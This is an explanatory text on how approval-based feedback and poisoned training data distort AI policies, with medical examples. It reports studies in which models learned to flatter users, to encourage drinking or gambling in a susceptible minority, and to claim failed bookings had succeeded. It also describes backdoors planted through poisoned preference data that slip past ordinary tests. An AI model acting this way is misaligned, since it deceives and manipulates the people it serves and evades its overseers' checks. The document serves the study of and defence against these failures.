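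Approval can also mislead when raters are careful and judge their own interests correctly, but differ from the people who will use the advice. Suppose one answer about painkillers is short and another adds a warning for people with kidney disease. The short answer is preferred by 70% of raters without the disease and 20% of raters with it. If 10% of the raters have the disease, the short answer gets 65% of the votes. In a clinic where half the patients have it, only 45% would choose the short answer. Adding more raters from the same pool wouldn't correct this, but weighting the two groups to match the clinic's patients would.

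Han and colleagues raise a similar concern about paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. Clicks come from actual users, but only those who choose to click, and some people may deliberately submit false ratings.

### How an average hides a harmed minority

Training on average approval can favour harmful advice even if every user rates the advice. Suppose bold advice pleases 98% of users and badly harms the other 2%, who click thumbs-down, while cautious advice harms nobody but pleases only 90%. Bold advice has the higher approval rate, so training selects it.

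If a pleasing answer counts as 1, a dull one as 0 and a serious harm as −50, bold advice is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02 per user, and cautious advice is worth 0.90. Cautious advice is better whenever the harm is more than four times as bad as a pleasing answer is good. Clicks don't measure how severe a harm is, because a thumbs-down counts the same whether the user disliked a joke or lost his savings. Users who don't yet know they have been harmed may also click thumbs-up, and if they all do, bold advice scores 100%.

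A language model can also treat users differently. If the conversation reveals which users will approve of bad advice, the policy with the highest reward gives bad advice to them and good advice to everyone else.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can find such a policy. The researchers trained a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by language models. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model on those with the highest and lowest ratings.

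In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. Despite its safety training, the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In another setting, a chatbot's booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

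The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes did not call the susceptible users gullible.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in examples from safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which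 is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, scores were the same as before training, probably because general test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the bad advice.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward harmful behaviour, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would give such ratings. It does show that a model can learn to exploit a small group without an attacker and without the developer intending it. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

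### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About half a year later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

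OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

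Changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while a click reward scores the flattering answer 0.6 above the honest one. If the click reward gets a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher overall, because its weighted lead on the primary reward (0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225) is larger than the flattering answer's weighted lead on clicks (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15). Suppose a second change halves the honest answer's lead on the primary reward to 0.15. Without the click reward, the honest answer still scores higher. With both changes, its weighted lead falls to 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11, which is less than 0.15, so the flattering answer scores higher.

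OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before real users see a model, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to approve a release. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

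The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the same statement, so advice that harmed 2% of them would harm 10 million people.

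OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It gives no figures for the weight of the click reward and does not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. Its account is therefore better evidence of why the review failed than of how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and will test for sycophancy before deployment.

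### What real users reward

Han and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They assigned Meta's users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

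The models became more cheerful, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. When training optimized too strongly for the reward, the model began to add endings that attract hearts, such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted the hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

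*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots in live use, describes related faults in thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. A medical chatbot trained this way might learn not to ask whether the patient has kidney disease.

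These studies measure only clicks, so they don't show what happened to the people who clicked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. A language model flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

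In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who had sent messages written by the chatbot and felt that the words were not really their own often expressed regret, and approval in these conversations was well below average. Approval was above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The minority of users who are harmed may therefore raise the average approval rate.

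Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different advice. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to the chatbot. Whether a policy that gives people what they want is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to select answers did not change the rate of risky ones much. This was better than one would expect from the user ratings, but the model did not reliably protect against risky answers.

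### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on affirming advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions (such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.

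The main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, this figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. The difference was 51 points for those posts and 48 points for the advice requests, where people affirmed the user 39% of the time.

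When the models clearly took a side on a harmful statement, they endorsed the user's action 47% of the time. A typical model took a clear side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it clearly endorsed about one in ten of the total. The influence on users may be greater than that rate suggests, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and were 13% more willing to use the model again. Across the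 experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Telling them that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

There was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more apologetic. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did, and all the participants lived in the United States. Cheng and colleagues show that approval rewards affirming advice, which gives developers a reason to produce it, but they did not train any models, so they do not show that this is how the 11 models came to give it.

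### Whether later measures can correct approval

Approval is still useful, and ignoring it would make some advice worse. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users notice faults that a developer's own tests miss. In Han and colleagues' work, the predicted number of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change across ten versions of the chatbot. Hearts and helpfulness also tended to rise together.

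A common proposal is to judge responses by longer-term outcomes, and OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. One such outcome is continued use, which Han and colleagues found was associated with hearts. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But rewarding continued use would still reward sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that affirming advice also made people more willing to return.

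Asking people later whether they are satisfied would work better for some harms. It could catch users who regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote, but it would probably miss those who still held a false belief and were grateful for it. To detect those cases, a developer would have to measure what happened, such as whether the man's blood pressure stayed under control or the relatives made up. Such outcomes take months to appear, are often private and have many causes besides the advice. Han and colleagues warn that even continued use is much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts are.

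Developers can limit how much approval counts. *CharacterFlywheel* describes stopping direct training on predicted clicks and using them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. This reduces the pressure to win approval but does not remove it. Shapira and colleagues show that picking top-ranked responses also amplifies a bias. If a model agrees with the user 30% of the time and the ranking always puts agreement first, the top-ranked of four responses will agree 76% of the time.

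A developer can also break results down by group. Among 10,000 rated conversations, a group that makes up 2% of users would account for about 200, enough to detect a large drop in its approval. But the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation approved of the advice that harmed them, so the harm would not have appeared in their ratings. To find it, a developer would have had to examine the advice itself, in conversations like those used for training.

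## Deliberate contamination of training data

Some users may give false ratings on purpose, and someone with access to a hospital's database could falsify treatment records. Researchers call this data poisoning. It can do much more damage than the same number of accidental errors, because the attacker chooses which records to change.

### An adversary who chooses the records

Researchers usually study poisoning with the ε-contamination model, in which an adversary may change a share ε of the data in any way. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a version for systems that learn by trial. The adversary knows the environment and the learning algorithm, sees each action and its result, and can replace the reward and the next state with anything. The only limit is that the adversary may interfere in at most εK of K episodes, where an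 episode is one complete course of decisions. When the system learns from stored data, the adversary reads the finished dataset and rewrites up to a share ε of it.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, 100 of them for patients with a rare complication. Half of these 100 patients received dose A and half received dose B. An adversary changes the records to list 20 patients who survived on dose A as dead and 20 who died on dose B as survivors.

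| | Survived on A | Survived on B | Survived among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True records | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 7,900 |
| After 40 changes | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 7,900 |

The changes affect 0.4% of the dataset and reverse the advice for these patients, while overall survival does not change. Twenty-one changes would be enough to put B ahead. By changing 1% of the dataset, the adversary could rewrite all 100 records of the complication, and overall survival would still move by at most one percentage point. Random errors in 1% of the dataset would affect only about one of those 100 records.

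If a situation accounts for a share s of the records, an adversary who can alter a share ε of the whole dataset can alter up to ε/s of the records on that situation. The rarest situations are therefore the easiest to corrupt. A larger dataset with the same proportions does not help. If 10,000 of a million records concerned the complication, an adversary who could alter 1% of the dataset could alter all of them.

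### A limit that more data cannot remove

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully overcome this kind of contamination. For any algorithm, there is an environment in which the learned policy has at least a one in four chance of falling short of the best policy by

ε / (2(1 − γ))

Here γ is the discount factor, and average rewards lie between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is ε/2 of the maximum, or 0.5% when ε is 1%.

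Like Everitt and colleagues' result on corrupted rewards, the proof uses two environments that look the same to the learner but have different best policies. Suppose dose B saves 50% of patients in each of two hospitals, while dose A saves 49% in the first and 51% in the second, so B is better in the first hospital and A in the second. If 10,000 patients in the first hospital receive A, about 4,900 survive. An adversary who records 200 of the deaths as survivals raises the recorded total to about 5,100, the number expected from honest records in the second hospital. An algorithm that receives these records cannot tell which hospital they came from, so its choice will be wrong in one of the two. With a million patients, the adversary could change 20,000 records, and the algorithm still couldn't tell the hospitals apart.

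Because outcomes vary by chance, so does the number of changes the adversary needs, but it falls within the limit at least half the time. In those cases the algorithm has at best an even chance of choosing correctly, which gives the one in four chance of a wrong choice.

A shortfall of half a percentage point is an average over all patients, so it can include serious harm that an adversary has concentrated on a few. In the example with the rare complication, giving B instead of A lowers overall survival by only 0.4 percentage points, but it lowers survival from 80% to 40% for patients with the complication.

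It is still unclear how close an algorithm can come to the theoretical limit. Zhang and colleagues show that the shortfall of natural policy gradient, a standard training method, grows at most with √ε, where ε is the corrupted share of the data, if the false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The method does not require knowing ε. The guarantee also depends on the number of actions, the discount factor and how well the starting situations cover those the best policy would meet. With 25 dose combinations, a discount factor of 0.95, ε at 1% and the best possible coverage, the main term of the bound is about 890, while the highest possible total reward is only 20. Ignoring constants, ε would have to be below about five in a million for the bound to fall below 20. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the theory does not guarantee it.

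### Guarantees for preference data

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to stored human preferences. Each record contains a pair of behaviours and a person's choice between them. The adversary may alter the choices, the descriptions of the behaviours, or both, in up to a fraction ε of the records.

Their approach first fits a reward model in a way that limits the influence of false records. It then considers all the reward models close to that one and looks for the policy whose worst result across them is best. This is a form of the pessimism described earlier for sepsis records. How much it can guarantee depends on coverage:

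| What the data must cover | How the guaranteed shortfall grows | Reduction when ε falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of behaviour | Nearly in proportion to ε | About 41 times |
| What a good policy would do, measured by the "generalized coverage ratio" | With √ε | 10 times |
| What a good policy would do, measured by the "relative condition number" | With a mix of √ε and ε^(1/4) | Between 3 and 10 times |

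Removing 99% of the false records therefore helps much less if the data cover only part of what could happen. All three bounds also grow quickly with the number of decisions in a sequence, and one grows with the cube of that number. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, which is a strong simplification for a language model.

### What experiments on poisoned preferences found

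Experiments with language models often test for a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The early study *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who wanted a model to give harmful answers whenever the phrase appeared. Falsifying 0.5% of the preference data reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer of two answers from 75% to 44% when the prompt contained the phrase.

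The final language model was harder to change. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, about 5% of the data had to be false, although less was enough when training lasted longer or the attack concerned a single topic. One reason is that the reward model scores the answers written during reinforcement learning, so the annotator can't label them. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the reward model was as accurate as before on prompts without the phrase.

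Later work found that poisoning a smaller share of the data can be enough with other training methods. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), tests with the PoisonBench benchmark showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and its effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.1% to 1% adds as much as going from 1% to 10%.

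Testing one stage of training at a time can also be misleading. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that first learned to copy example answers and then learned from preferences. Poisoned examples in the first stage planted a backdoor, but later training on clean preference data made it almost completely ineffective. In the version with a separate reward model, poisoning only the preference stage, with 5% of its data corrupted, also had little effect. When the researchers poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked. They conclude that clean training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. A developer who checked the effect of each dataset separately could therefore approve both poisoned datasets.

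Some planted preferences carry over only partly to new questions. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to favour answers with a negative view of AI. After training, the models preferred such answers on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they expressed the view much less consistently on new prompts. Their benchmark scores still improved, so a developer who checked only those scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

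Some theoretical work also examines how many false labels an attack needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses DPO for a simple class of policies, in which each flipped label shifts the training update by a fixed, limited amount. The minimum number of flips therefore grows with how strongly the honest data pulls training away from the policy the adversary wants. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of false comparisons an adversary must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. In these settings, an attack on a larger honest dataset needs more false labels, but the larger dataset does not protect against an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data.

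In all these experiments the researchers poisoned the data themselves, so the results show what is possible and not how often it happens.

### Removing the records that fit worst

Many defences assume that false records look different from the rest. Zhang and colleagues use this assumption in a filter for the regression that estimates the values of actions. The filter fits the regression to all the records and measures how strongly each one pulls on the result. It then removes records with unusually strong pulls and refits the regression, repeating these steps until the pulls vary no more than expected.

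They tested the filter on six simulated robots with 1% of episodes corrupted by reversed and exaggerated rewards. The ordinary algorithm failed completely, and in one test it taught a robot to run backwards. The filtered version performed about as well as it did without the attack. The filter was worse at detecting milder false rewards, but on the hardest task those did little harm even to the ordinary algorithm. When false rewards can be of any size, the filter's guarantee is weaker than it is for rewards within the normal range, and the upper limit on its shortfall grows with ε^(1/4).

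An adversary can't exaggerate false preferences in this way, because each one is only a choice between two options. Mandal and colleagues therefore remove the choices that are least likely under the reward model. Their procedure starts with a guess at the reward, calculates the likelihood of each recorded choice, and sets aside the least likely share ε. It then fits the reward to the remaining choices, recalculates the likelihood of all the choices, and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. If the adversary may also have altered the descriptions of the behaviours, those descriptions must first go through another filter. The procedure requires an estimate of ε and may not find the best subset.

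It can also remove the wrong records. In the example with the rare complication, most patients on A died and most on B survived in the altered data. The records that fit this pattern worst are the 20 remaining survivors on A and the 10 remaining deaths on B, all of which are genuine. Removing them would leave data in which every patient on A died and every patient on B survived.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much flipping each comparison's label would affect training. They then remove the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, without having to guess which labels are false. The size of the effect depends only on how different the two responses are, so the adversary cannot change it by flipping the label. The defender must supply K, an upper limit on the number of flips.

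The remaining error has two parts. One comes from false labels that survive the trimming, and the other comes from the loss of honest comparisons. With N comparisons in total, the paper gives this limit on the combined error in the training update:

(K·d + T) / N + K·d / (N − K)

T is the sum of the K largest possible effects, and d is the largest effect among the comparisons that remain. The first term covers the honest data lost to trimming, and the second covers the flipped comparisons that trimming misses. Without trimming, the K flips could shift the update by at most T/N, so the guarantee with trimming is never better than the one without it. Trimming can still help in practice, because the first term is a worst case. If the removed comparisons carried roughly the same information as the rest, losing them changes the update little. In the paper's experiments, trimming helped most when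 the adversary had flipped the comparisons with the largest effects. A softer version keeps all the comparisons but gives less weight to those with large effects.

### Learning a correction for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but let the model treat some of them as mistakes. Their method, R³M, adds a correction c to the usual preference formula for each comparison:

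chance of the recorded choice = 1 / (1 + e^−(lead + c))

The lead is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A large correction can explain a surprising choice without any change to the scores, but training also charges a penalty of λ × c, so most corrections stay at zero. The method alternates between two steps. It calculates the best correction for each comparison with the scores fixed, and then adjusts the scores with the corrections fixed. The first step has an exact solution:

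c = ln(1/λ − 1) − lead, or 0 if this is negative

Suppose λ is 0.3 and a rater chose a response that the model scores 2 points below the other. The correction is then 0.85 + 2 = 2.85. It reduces the comparison's pull on the lead from 0.88 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparison can pull harder than λ, so one false label has limited influence.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can recover the true reward if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so that their share approaches zero. If an adversary controls a fixed 1% of the labels, part of the error bound does not shrink as the dataset grows. This agrees with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues.

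In tests on three simulated robots with several kinds of false preferences, R³M had a higher average score than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings, though the results often overlapped. The hardest setting reversed the 25% of comparisons in which one option was most clearly better. In that setting, R³M reached only 16% to 26% of the score that training on the true reward achieved, compared with 8% to 21% for ordinary training.

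R³M also improved results on two public preference datasets that nobody had deliberately altered. With another language model as judge, a model trained with R³M beat the model it started from 64% of the time in dialogue and 62% of the time on summaries, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary DPO. A simpler method, which trained a model, discarded doubtful comparisons and trained again, did slightly better on summaries but took twice as much computation.

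### Comparing the records with a trusted set

A defender who has some verified records can use them to judge the rest. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) train a classifier to distinguish verified trajectories from those in the main dataset. A trajectory that the classifier gives a probability d of being from the verified set gets a weight of d/(1 − d). One that looks equally typical of both sets gets a weight of 1, and one with a d of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.11. The method limits weights to between 0.001 and 2, then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, with higher-weighted trajectories counting more in training.

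The user can apply this defence without knowing how the data were corrupted or how many of them are false, but the verified records must be clean and representative, and the classifier must be accurate. If a share α of the main dataset is false, clean courses may need a weight of up to 1/(1 − α), so an upper limit of 2 on the weights is certain to be high enough only when α is at most 50%.

On four simulated robots, the method kept more than 80% of its original performance with up to 60% of the data corrupted. It beat the best alternative in 93% of the settings, but was 3% to 7% worse in some settings with little corruption. The verified set was fairly large, at 20% of the expert recordings, and the corruption consisted of simple changes, such as added noise or reversed rewards, that were not designed to fool the classifier. The method also did well when the entire main dataset was corrupt,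 which the theory does not explain, since that dataset had no clean data to favour.

Because the policy only copies actions, false rewards affect it less than they affect most methods. But for the same reason, it can't use rewards to find better actions. If it were trained on hospital records, it would at best reproduce the decisions of the doctors in the verified set.

### Planning for the worst true reward

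Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, base their defense on the adversary's likely aims. They assume that the adversary makes the smallest change to the rewards that will make a chosen policy look best. A defender who sees the altered rewards can then work out which true rewards could have led to them, and pick the policy with the best worst-case result among those possibilities. In an example with four states, the adversary's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards and the defender's policy scored 0.03, while the best possible score was 0.34.

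The defence has no such guarantee if the adversary changes more than necessary. Defences of this type are also cautious by design. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar choice among methods for preference data, where some rely on assumptions about the errors that may be unrealistic, while others prepare for the worst case and tend to be too conservative. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that existing defences gave only limited protection against flipped labels in earlier experiments.

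### When the unusual records are genuine

A common objection to robust training is that it may discard rare but correct records. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that R³M may treat uncorrupted data as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly. This can improve learning elsewhere, but it does not help the model learn the reward in those regions.

Honest disagreement can have the same effect. In the earlier example about painkillers, 65% of raters preferred the short answer, but most raters with kidney disease preferred the one with a warning. Ordinary training would give the short answer a lead corresponding to a 65% chance of being chosen. R³M with a λ of 0.3 would increase that lead to one corresponding to 84%, because the method treats part of the disagreement as error. A λ of 0.65 or more would avoid this distortion but give false labels more influence.

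A trusted set may not protect rare cases either. If a hospital verifies 100 records chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them concerns a complication found in 1% of patients. The classifier could then mistake genuine records of the complication for corrupt ones.

The lower bound explains why a better algorithm can't remove this problem. Suppose the records show that patients with the rare complication do better on B, while other patients do better on A. The data could be identical whether this pattern is real or an adversary created it. The hospital could lose 40 percentage points of survival among patients with the complication either by discarding a real pattern and giving them A or by trusting a false one and giving them B. When the losses are equal, discarding the records makes sense only if forgery is more likely than a real effect. That is probably untrue of most hospital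 databases, but it could be true of ratings from anonymous users.

The hospital could settle the question with information from outside the dataset, by comparing the 100 records with the original charts. This is much less work than checking all 10,000. Developers who collect preferences can also make poisoning harder. Rando and Tramèr suggest having different people write the prompt and rank the answers. In the dataset they used, the same annotator did both.

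## Detecting a policy that has been shifted

An error in the records or the reward can shift a policy's advice without lowering its observed reward, so a hospital needs another way to test the policy before giving its advice to patients. Most tests reuse old records, so they can repeat the errors that shifted the policy.

### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under another policy, such as the doctors' own. A common method is importance sampling, which counts some patients more heavily than others so that the records resemble those the new policy would have produced. In the basic version that Gottesman and colleagues described in 2018, each patient's weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision:

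weight = product of [ new policy's probability of the recorded treatment / doctors' probability of it ]

estimated value = average of [ weight × total reward ]

Suppose a patient survived after three decisions, for a reward of 100.

| Decision | Recorded treatment | Doctors' probability | New policy's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fluid only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Fluid and a low vasopressor dose | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
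| 3 | Low vasopressor dose only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Her weight is 1.6 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 4.8. In her situation, the new policy would choose this course of treatment 4.8 times as often as the doctors did, so she counts as 4.8 patients.

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always recommend the same treatment in a given state. Such a policy gives each recorded treatment a probability of either 1 or 0. If it agrees with all three of her recorded treatments, her weight is 1/0.50 × 1/0.40 × 1/0.25 = 20. If it disagrees with even one, her weight is 0 and her record has no effect on the estimate.

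Long stays rarely pass this filter. If the doctors and the policy agree on each decision half the time, they agree on every decision for one patient in 8 when a stay has three decisions, but for only one in 8,192 when it has 13, the average in the sepsis data.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the loss by learning a policy from 80% of their patients and testing it on the other 3,855, across 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 time steps. The team also tested a policy that always picks the doctors' most common treatment, which is the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' habits. Even that policy left only 167 usable patients, with an average stay of 6 steps, so the estimates for both policies came from small and unusual groups.

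The number of usable patients is one measure of effective sample size, meaning how many records really bear on the estimate. A stricter measure takes account of unequal weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose 24 of the 25 usable patients have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 20. The effective sample size is 44² / 424 = 4.6, and one patient accounts for almost half the total weight.

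Without the refinements that Gottesman and colleagues tried, the estimates were often many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients brought the estimates back into a realistic range but added some bias. Estimates from a model of how patients respond to treatment varied much less but were too optimistic, with values of 50 to 70. In this set-up, a value of about 50 means that nobody dies, and 70 would also require stays to be about half as long.

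A method that combined the weights with such a model made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the model. *Position* (2024), a critical paper on reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, notes that studies use different evaluation methods, so a reported gain may be partly due to the choice of method.

### Policies that ought to fail

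Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving any treatment and one that chose treatments at random. With the model-free method, never treating patients looked best, ahead of the doctors and the learned policy, because only untreated patients matched that policy, and they were less ill. The same selection effect came up in the dispute over the AI Clinician.

Some researchers avoid weights and plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy advised. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, following the advice seems to save lives. However, policies that advised random doses or no treatment produced the same U-shaped curve as the learned policy. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

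The curve for no treatment arises because the difference from the advised dose is just the dose given, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. The other curves look similar because of how the researchers grouped doses. One of the five levels is zero and the next three are tiny compared with the largest doses, so most advice is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such plots and asking clinicians whether the advice makes sense.

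A practical check that needs no new data is to run deliberately bad policies, such as random treatment or no treatment, through the same evaluation as the learned policy. If they score about as well, the learned policy's score is not evidence that it is good.

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026), for example, compares three simple rules on 500 intensive-care stays, using an estimated organ-failure score where lower is better. Always giving intravenous fluid scores 62.1, giving it only to patients above a severity threshold scores 65.9, and never giving it scores 68.6. The never-treat rule comes last, as it should, but treating everyone scores better than treating only the sicker patients, which is less reassuring because too much fluid is harmful. The study used only stays with complete data for 20 decisions, which excludes patients who died or recovered early.

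In *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), a random policy averages a reward of −8.27, well below the averages for the doctors and every learned policy. These scores come from simulated patients, so they also depend on how well the simulator represents the effects of treatment.

An evaluation can still be flawed even if it gives a bad policy a low score. In the earlier severity example, confounding made a helpful treatment look deadly, so a never-treat policy would have scored suspiciously well. If confounding instead makes a useless treatment look helpful, the never-treat policy scores worst, as expected, and the check misses the confounding.

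### Methods that use more of the records

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need whole courses of treatment to match. It estimates values much as Q-learning does, but uses the action the tested policy would take next instead of the action with the highest estimate:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, policy's action in s′) ]

The method can use every recorded decision, even if the doctors later departed from the policy. But it has to extrapolate when the policy chooses treatments with few records, so it can still be badly wrong about those treatments.

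*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) is an example of current practice. Its policies assign a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations instead of choosing one, which Gottesman and colleagues had recommended because it keeps more records in use. Three evaluation models with different random starting points score each policy on 500 patients set aside for the final test. The researchers fitted these models separately from the one that helped select the treatments, so the evaluation is less likely to repeat that model's overestimate of a treatment. They also analysed 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing. However, all three evaluation models were trained on the same records, so their agreement does not rule out an error in those records.

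A policy's own value estimates can be much higher than those from a separate evaluation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs to prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling was not a practical alternative because its effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the cohort.

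Separate evaluation may still fail to identify the best policy. When Chun (2026) compared several methods for learning vasopressor doses, importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both gave variable results with overlapping confidence intervals.

### How much hidden confounding a result can withstand

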